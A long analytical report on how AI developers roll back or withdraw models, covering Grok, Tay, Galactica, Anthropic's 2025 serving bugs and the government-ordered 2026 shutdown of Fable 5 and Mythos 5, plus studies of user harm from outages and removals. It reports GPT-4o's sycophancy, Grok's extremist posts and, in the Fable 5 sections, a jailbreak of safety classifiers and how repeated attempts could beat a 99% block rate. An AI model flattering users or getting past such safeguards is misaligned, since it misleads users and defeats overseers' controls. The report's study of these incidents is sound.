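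xAI withdrew one feature and left another running. It froze Grok's public account, but people could still talk to the chatbot in private, as reported in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This was a sensible place to divide the service, since a public post can reach millions of people and a private answer reaches one. The old instructions also concerned how Grok interpreted posts on X, so the private chat may not have had the same fault. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

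xAI stopped the replies without knowing their cause, which it identified in a later investigation. But to roll back a fault, a developer has to know which change to reverse. When diagnosis is likely to take days, shutting down the affected feature may be the only fast option.

A week later, xAI dealt with a milder fault while keeping the model in service. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some open-ended questions, and xAI changed the system prompt in response.

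The decisions to withdraw Tay and Galactica were easier because little depended on either. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after 16 hours in March 2016, when users had led it to post racist messages. Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica in November 2022, and testers complained that it produced material that looked real but was essentially pseudo-science, Silicon Republic reported. Meta's team paused it after three days and offered the models to researchers instead, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

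Meta only partly withdrew Galactica. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the model's code. Closing the website therefore removed only the easiest way to reach the model.

Companies still withdraw new features quickly. Meta removed an Instagram AI feature in July 2026 after privacy complaints (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes a series of such withdrawals. An established model is harder to remove. GPT-4o had devoted users by August 2025, when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT but soon restored it (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026).

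### Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025

Rollbacks are more complicated when one model runs on several kinds of hardware. The three bugs that degraded Claude in 2025 overlapped, and Anthropic fixed them for different users on different dates.

| Bug | Where it occurred | Start | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own platforms and partner clouds | August 5 | Began September 4, finished September 18 |
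| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own platforms | August 25 | Opus models August 28, Sonnet 4 September 2 |
| Faulty choice of words | Haiku 3.5 and probably some of Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own platforms | August 25 | Haiku 3.5 September 4, Opus 3 September 12 |

The routing bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change to load balancing made it much more common. The bug affected the same people repeatedly, because the server that answered a request usually received the follow-up messages too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

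Misconfigured servers with Google's chips caused the corrupted output. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or made obvious errors in code. The remaining bug was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround had hidden this problem since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

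Anthropic deploys changes to a small canary group first, but it acknowledges that its tests did not capture the problems users were reporting. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores held up. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The word-choice bug was intermittent, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints contradicted one another. When complaints surged on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

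The routing fix took two weeks to reach every cloud, but some of the delay in the other repairs was unrelated to distribution. Anthropic undid a change to its serving software for Opus 4.1 on August 28, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025). By then the Opus models had been giving degraded answers for 56.5 hours, a figure cited in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025). Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output for another five days. Similarly, Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had resolved the word-choice bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, then found on September 12 that Opus 3 had the bug too, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

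Anthropic seems to have staggered these rollbacks because it did not yet know which models had the faults, not because it was being careful with the fallback. If it had reversed the August 25 changes on every model at the first sign of trouble, it would probably have spared Sonnet 4 users those five days. With a synchronized rollback, a developer can act before it works out exactly who is affected. Anthropic eventually did this for the word-choice bug, rolling back Sonnet 4 as a precaution even though engineers could not reproduce the bug there.

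InfoQ quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether flexibility in hardware was worth the harm to development speed and customers. Mixed hardware makes a fault harder to find and slower to remove but, judging by the table, it can also keep the fault from reaching everyone. The output and word-choice bugs never reached the partner clouds, and at its worst the routing bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, compared with 16% overall.

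### Settings and prompts in 2026

The voluntary reversals that OpenAI and Anthropic documented in 2026 involved settings, prompts and surrounding software, not model weights. On January 10, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at its lower settings and accidentally did the same at the "Extended" setting. It restored the Extended setting's thinking time on February 4.

Anthropic had a longer series of problems with Claude Code. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. At first Anthropic kept the new default and made the setting easier to find, but most users never changed it, and the company restored the old default on April 7. A developer that offers an earlier model version as an option,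 instead of moving users to it, should likewise expect most of them not to switch.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasons for its actions. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by employees all missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic released a corrected version on April 10, six days before it introduced the 100-word limit.

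These changes reached different groups of users on different schedules, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic has promised more gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays with a limited group for a while before it reaches more users. These measures should expose fewer people to each fault, but they also mean that more versions will be running at once, which is part of what made these faults hard to diagnose. Gradual rollouts will help most if engineers can match each complaint to the exact version that caused it.

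AI may speed up diagnosis. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, the model found the March 26 bug, but the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not.

### How long the reversals took

The next table separates the time before a developer made its first correction from the time it then took to finish. The choice between synchronized and staggered rollback affects only the second.

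| Fault | Release to first correction | First correction to completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | 3 days | About 2 days |
| Grok, extremist posts | 16 hours | Not published |
| Claude, wrong servers | 30 days | 14 days |
| Claude, corrupted output | 3 days | 5 days |
| Claude, choice of words | 10 days | At least 8 days |
| GPT-5.2, thinking time | 25 days | Same day |
| Claude Code, lower default reasoning | 34 days | Single change |
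| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 15 days | Single release |
| Claude Code, length limit | 4 days | Single release |

In most of these cases, users were exposed to the fault for longer before the first correction than after it, so better detection would have helped them more than a faster rollback. That may not hold for the most dangerous faults. If a researcher privately reports a jailbreak before anyone has exploited it, nearly all the harm that the developer can still prevent would occur after the first correction.

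The GPT-4o rollback shows that a developer can move a service with 500 million weekly users to an earlier model in about a day, but not whether OpenAI could have done it safely in two hours. For part of that day, free users were back on the earlier model while paid subscribers still had the faulty one, so OpenAI could have compared complaints and errors in the two groups. It published no such comparison, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the slower pace prevented any problems.

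The developers also wrote most of this record and decided what to include. Altman announced that the GPT-4o rollback reached free users first, but neither of OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o mentions this. OpenAI lists no further model rollbacks in its release notes up to August 18, 2026, but a company can correct a fault without announcing it, and no list includes faults that nobody noticed.

The fast, complete withdrawals in this record are of Tay and the Galactica demonstration, which few people depended on, and of Grok's public replies, one feature of a larger service. The largest gap in the record is that none of the three companies has described choosing to withdraw a widely used model from everyone at once. The closest example is Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, which the company carried out under a government order.

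## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide, under a government order and against its wishes. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence of when a developer would choose a synchronized withdrawal, but it is the best evidence so far of how one works, because outsiders logged it almost to the minute and Anthropic, its partners and US officials all gave accounts of it.

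### From launch to order in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was generally available, with safety classifiers that screened for risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

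In its launch post, Anthropic described these classifiers as deliberately overcautious and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior, in more than 1,000 hours of trying, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with senior US officials on Thursday, June 11. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief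 executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic said in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details in the first call and simply asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

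The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person worldwide, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), adds that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

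### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

The letter left Anthropic free to serve Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everybody.

None of the usual ways of dividing up a withdrawal would have helped. Blocking every region outside the United States would still have left foreigners inside the country with access, and a customer's subscription plan doesn't indicate their citizenship. Many people also used Fable 5 through another company's product, such as GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Anthropic's customer was then the other company, which probably didn't know its users' nationalities either.

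Anthropic had already approved each organization that used Mythos 5, which should have made the model much easier to handle. But the order applied to individuals. A large American security company is likely to employ some foreigners, and its managers could hardly have checked everyone's citizenship on a Friday evening.

Two weeks later, the government changed the rule to one that Anthropic could enforce. A letter of June 26, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed listed organizations "and their foreign national employees" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic began to apply the rule by switching on the listed organizations' accounts.

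A developer can stagger a withdrawal only by customer attributes it already records. To keep Fable 5 available to Americans that Friday, Anthropic and its partners would have needed proof of citizenship from all their users. Collecting that in advance would be expensive and intrusive, and the next order might depend on a different attribute, such as a customer's profession or the country where a company's owners live. A more realistic option is to keep a list of verified organizations that do critical work, so that a developer could at least ask a government to exempt hospitals or network defenders before everyone loses access.

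A week's notice would also have helped, because Anthropic could have asked its business customers to certify which of their staff were American and perhaps kept some of those customers on the models.

### Four and a half hours on a Friday evening

Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice, says the suspension began at 8:50 p.m. Eastern time. But Willison (2026), a programmer, reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* still having access to Fable 5 after that, and then running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it failed.

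| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison still has Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke both models |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 p.m. | The script gets an error |
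| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic's status page reports elevated errors on Opus 4.8 |

By this record, the shutdown took 4 hours and 38 minutes from the arrival of the order, about three times the 90 minutes that officials had reportedly demanded earlier. Willison tested only one account, so other users may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic has not explained how it spent the time. Lawyers presumably had to read the letter and managers had to decide what it required, so the technical work may have been quick, although 69 minutes passed between the public announcement and the error.

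During that hour, the public knew that Fable 5 was about to be shut down, and at least some people could still use it. The public also knew roughly what the alleged jailbreak was, because Willison had already quoted Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Releasing that description before cutting off access would have been a mistake if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. A developer facing a severe jailbreak should cut off access before describing the fault, although customers then get no warning and no time to save their work.

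Netlify, a web-hosting company that passes its customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice that Fable 5 requests were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). The notice went up at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday, more than six hours after Willison's error. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, June 15, though Fable 5 did not return for more than two weeks after that. Anyone relying on such notices to date the shutdown could easily get the dates wrong.

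### Errors, interrupted agents and a weaker model

The effect on users depended on their software. Willison's script received a "not found" error with advice to use Opus 4.8. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day and left the other Claude models available. One customer of the code editor Cursor asked for a refund in the forum thread *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, having upgraded to the Ultra plan specifically to use Fable 5.

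Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were harder to deal with than chats. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a developer named Gene who had built a project around Fable 5 and wanted to make sure Opus 4.8 could take it over. Gene planned to have Fable 5 improve the documentation and write answer keys for a set of tests, then give Opus 4.8 the code and documents and see whether it could pass without coaching. Gene expected this to take 10 days, but the order came after about one. Two agents that Gene relied on for judgment switched to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Gene declared the most serious class of incident, took central control of the project and shut off its timers and scheduled jobs.

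A hard error stops a program but makes the problem obvious. An automatic switch keeps the program running, possibly on a model that is not good enough for the job, and the program's owner may not notice for some time. Gene noticed the switch and stopped the automated work. An error is probably the safer default for unattended agents that can spend money or change important files. A chat user who only wants an answer is usually better off with the switch.

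The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Many business customers of Copilot had probably never used it, since GitHub was rolling it out gradually and their administrators had to turn it on. Anthropic had also told subscribers at launch that it would remove Fable 5 from their standard plans on June 23 because of uncertain capacity, so they had reason not to rely on it. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model, according to Nolan, but few of them can have rebuilt an essential process around it in three days. Still, even after that short time, Gene feared most that he had "created everything for Fable" in a form that Opus could not use. If a developer withdrew a model after a year, many more customers would probably be in Gene's position.

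The shutdown also tested whether the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could handle the extra load. Errors on Opus 4.8 began four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5, which is consistent with an overload. But Anthropic gave no cause, and the status log copied by IsDown also lists errors on several Claude models on June 10 and 11, when Fable 5 was running normally. The log then lists no incidents for the weekend. Opus 4.8 had more problems the following week, including 42 minutes of elevated errors reported in Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports errors on several models on June 23.

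This was a fairly easy test. Most Fable 5 users had presumably been on an older Claude model earlier that week, and the switch came on a Friday night, when offices in America and Europe were closed. Opus 4.8 may have had trouble handling the load, but there is no sign in the log of the kind of self-sustaining collapse that Huang and colleagues documented.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Administration officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the workaround, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion.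 Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this to the company.

Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One told FOX Business that the company had been reckless. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a Politico interview in which another called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before Congress. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress pressed for details, Kessler said that assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

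Anthropic objected that officials had recalled a widely deployed model because of a narrow jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry can fail in this way, so applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

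The argument about halting all deployments is weaker than it looks. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's capability level, so the government could have applied its standard to Anthropic alone without being inconsistent. Anthropic's publicity had encouraged this view. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

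Anthropic's position is better supported by the evidence. It named the tasks in Amazon's report and the other models that could do them, while the officials who described a much broader bypass published no test results. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That does not rule out a serious flaw in the original safeguards, but it fits poorly with the claim that testers had unlocked all of Mythos 5's capabilities.

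The case for a fast shutdown depended on how dangerous the jailbreak was, which the officials and Anthropic disputed. If the officials were right, a fast and complete shutdown was the correct response, because a staggered one would have achieved little against a foreign intelligence service until the last step of the rollback. On Anthropic's view, the shutdown prevented almost no harm, so even a short interruption was unjustified. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

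The case for withdrawing Mythos 5 was different. Its users already had permission to use the hacking abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards unlocked, and they used them to protect software. Withdrawing Mythos 5 could reduce the risk that someone would pass it to a hostile government, but it also took a tool away from defenders. Axios reported that the loss had hampered the cyber capabilities of America's allies.

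### The fallback model could do the same thing

Over the two weeks after the shutdown, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the year before. Anthropic had already said in June that publicly available models could find these vulnerabilities without a jailbreak.

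Moving users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 did not make anyone safer from the behavior in the report. Someone looking for those vulnerabilities on Saturday morning could have asked Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model and gotten an answer more easily than from Fable 5. Every recent model can read code and find its mistakes, so this would be true even if the models shared no training data or filters.

Falling back could still have reduced a larger danger. Opus 4.8 cannot match the most advanced hacking abilities of Mythos 5, so if the same jailbreak could also have unlocked those, removing Fable 5 would have cut off access to abilities that no fallback had. Anthropic's comparison can't settle whether it could, because it covers only the few things that Amazon's researchers got the model to do, and a weak model can match a strong one on easy tasks. To find out, testers would have to apply the jailbreak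 to tasks that only Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such ability, but it gave no details of any test of that kind.

Before a rollback, a developer can make a similar comparison in a few hours by running the prompts that revealed the fault on the candidate fallback models and checking whether the harmful answers persist. If they do, the rollback will deprive users of a better model for little or no gain in safety, and the developer should look for a filter or a different fallback. Anthropic made some of this comparison before its June 12 statement, but the results could not affect the outcome because the order concerned who could use the models, not how the models behaved.

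### A return in stages

After the June 26 letter, Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to roughly 100 approved organizations, all American, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for several days only the version with fewer safeguards was available. This order makes sense if the main protection is knowing who the users are.

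On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 to users worldwide through its own apps and programming service, and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a successful test on Amazon's cloud the same day. GitHub announced that Copilot had Fable 5 back that day too, in a post copied by traeai (2026). According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Google's and Microsoft's customers soon regained access. Anthropic later added the dates of the suspension to Claude's system prompt because the model's training data ended before these events. Willison published the passage in August.

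Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so users may still be able to get this work done even when Fable 5 is blocked from doing it. Anthropic considers that acceptable because it regards the work as routine defense.

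The 99% figure applies to one technique, and a determined attacker would try others. An attacker could also repeat the same technique. At a 1% success rate, about 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic expects the answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. It also keeps records of Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, which gives it a chance to spot someone who tries hundreds of times.

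The stricter classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is much of what people use Fable 5 for. At launch Anthropic had reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, but it published no new figure when it announced the stricter classifier. According to a later Anthropic support page, the checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger the switch to an Opus model even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

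The staged return did little to test this classifier. The organizations that went first were using Mythos 5, which does not have Fable 5's restrictions on hacking, so Anthropic could not learn from them how often the new classifier would interrupt a programmer. Fable 5 then returned to users of all Anthropic's own products on a single day. Within days, some of them complained that its performance had declined, possibly because the classifier was sending more of their requests to a weaker model. A canary release of the classifier could have caught the problem if Anthropic had counted the harmless requests it blocked, but customers who had been without the model for almost three weeks would not have welcomed another delay.

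## Studies of what happens when users lose or change a model

Fable 5's customers had used the model for only three days, so their experience is a poor guide to what people lose when a developer withdraws a model they have relied on for a year. Economists have measured how losing access to a chatbot through a ban or an outage affected people's work. Other researchers have collected protests from people attached to a chatbot that its maker changed or removed. Experiments and benchmark results provide some evidence about what happens when a different model takes over. None of this research concerns an emergency rollback, but it helps in judging how much harm an interruption does, whether a slower withdrawal would reduce it, and whether the fallback model is likely to be safer.

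### Work during bans and outages

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, citing privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month. The ban was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbors. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used GitHub records on more than 8,000 professional developers in Italy, Austria and France. An Italian developer's chance of publishing a software release fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban, then returned to normal.

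That result is weaker than it looks, because only developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile showed the drop. On an average day, only 2.4% of them published a release. Their total activity on the site did not clearly change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced the paper with a larger study. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days before the ban and four after.

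In the new paper, the ban had no significant overall effect on how much code Italians produced or how good it was. But they closed fewer issues, which are the bug reports and requests attached to a project. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third, from a base of 1.4%. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. For two days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky think novices may have been losing time to answers they could not recognize as faulty, though they can't rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction.

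The Italian ban therefore does not show that losing a chatbot halves developers' output, though it doesn't show that the loss is harmless either, because developers had alternatives. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available. Google searches for VPN services, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of the anonymity network Tor both jumped after the ban. An AI company that withdraws a model country by country should expect the same evasion. Financial analysts seem to have had more trouble than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

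Programmers rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023. In *AIDA*, Wenbin Wu (2026) compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers of AI and related services between January 2025 and October 2026. Wu compared it with trading records from Ethereum, a public blockchain. Some Ethereum traders run programs that profit from price differences between exchanges. The blockchain records when they release a new program and when their existing programs trade, so Wu could measure the two separately.

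On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts that released a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% one day later, 66% after two days and 123% after three. Over the four days together, releases were about 15% below normal. Programs that were already running generally kept trading at their normal rate. (Forced sales of borrowers' collateral did become rarer during outages, but the decline did not clearly start and stop with them, and Wu leaves it unexplained.)

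These figures give a rough idea of how much interrupted work people make up later. The shortfall over the first three days came to 0.85 of an ordinary day's releases, and the rebound recovered 0.23 of a day's releases, a little over a quarter of the shortfall. The estimate is uncertain because the rebound could have been due to chance. The blockchain also doesn't record who uses which AI tool, so Wu infers the connection from the timing. The same accounts kept releasing other kinds of software at close to the usual rate, which supports the connection. The evidence is more mixed on Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum. Traders there created fewer programs during OpenAI's outages, but an analysis of every AI company's outages showed no change.

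A program that an AI model helped to write keeps working when the model is down. The trading programs in Wu's study have to act within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a language model to answer. An AI agent that calls a model at every step would stop immediately, and its owner would lose the agent's work and whatever depended on it. The effect on people can fall between these two. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned its methods.

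Stock traders seem to react within minutes when a chatbot goes down. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) found a drop of about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found a 5.6% drop among small investors, which remained after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that these investors' trades usually moved in line with a measure of AI sentiment about each stock, but not during outages.

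All these studies measure a complete loss of one service. In a rollback, another model normally takes over, so most users should lose less. The studies are more useful for judging what happens if the fallback fails or the developer has none. A few hours without a chatbot slowed people's work, and some took days to catch up, but work did not stop in any of the studies.

### Replika's overnight change

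Some users are not consoled by a replacement model that does the same tasks. Many subscribers to Replika, an AI companion app, treat their companion as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because minors could reach sexual content. The order applied only in Italy and gave Luka 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements, but Luka removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide without warning, and companions that had flirted with their users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject".

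In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the update, about 23 negative and 24 positive posts appeared each day. Afterwards, there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day, and the share of negative posts was unusually high on almost every day for nearly a month. No such shift occurred in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. Forum moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

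The people who post in such forums are probably more attached to the app than most of its users. De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In a second survey, 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses, using a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Both surveys also recruited from fan communities, so they show how strong the attachment can be without measuring how common it is.

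In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companion. De Freitas and colleagues expected such an option to ease the sense of loss, because they think users grieve when they feel that something else has replaced the original companion. A rollback or an interim mitigation could also cause this feeling. For example, a new system prompt that makes a chatbot noticeably colder might upset an attached user as much as new weights would.

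### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first abruptly and then with notice. The two removals are the closest thing to a comparison between fast and slow withdrawal. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying customers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did not reverse that decision.

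In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% of them expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described it as part of the writer's work. One person who had named the model Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Another, who used it in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow.

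Lai also looked for complaints about lost choice. Of the posts that mentioned it, 28% used the language of rights and consent, compared with 15% of other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief were not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. This suggests that offering a choice might reduce anger at the company without reducing grief much, but the evidence is weak. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and calling a change "forced" is already close to making an argument about rights.

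The second removal drew more posts than the first, even though users had two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Yiwen Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Option to keep or restore | Reaction |
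|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | After about seven weeks, for earlier users | Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Very little | Within days, for paying users | First peak of #keep4o posts |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | None for regular use in ChatGPT | Highest peak of #keep4o posts |

Two weeks' notice was not enough to prevent a large protest by attached users, but this does not show that notice makes things worse. By February the protesters had a hashtag, an organized movement and a previous victory, and they knew this removal was probably final. Notice also gives people time to campaign, so the number of posts can rise even if each person suffers less. Nobody measured users' distress directly before and after either removal.

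In 42% of the protest posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o. In 46%, they wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility. They asked for a smoother transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, in only 12%. These percentages are approximate because Yiwen Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and had not finished checking its work against human judgment.

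Of the posts that made demands, 21% objected to changes in how ChatGPT behaved while GPT-4o was still available. A post could make more than one demand. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. This switching is close to a staggered withdrawal by topic. It limited the supposedly risky behavior without removing the model, but users still resented it.

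Staggering a rollback does not automatically give users notice or choice. A user who is moved in the third step without a message experiences the same abrupt change as one moved in the first. A developer could also announce a synchronized shutdown a week ahead, giving everyone time to save their conversations. After users protested, Luka and OpenAI both tried letting people go back to the old version, but that is the riskiest remedy when the old version is dangerous. A developer could more safely offer an archive of past conversations or an explanation of what changed and why.

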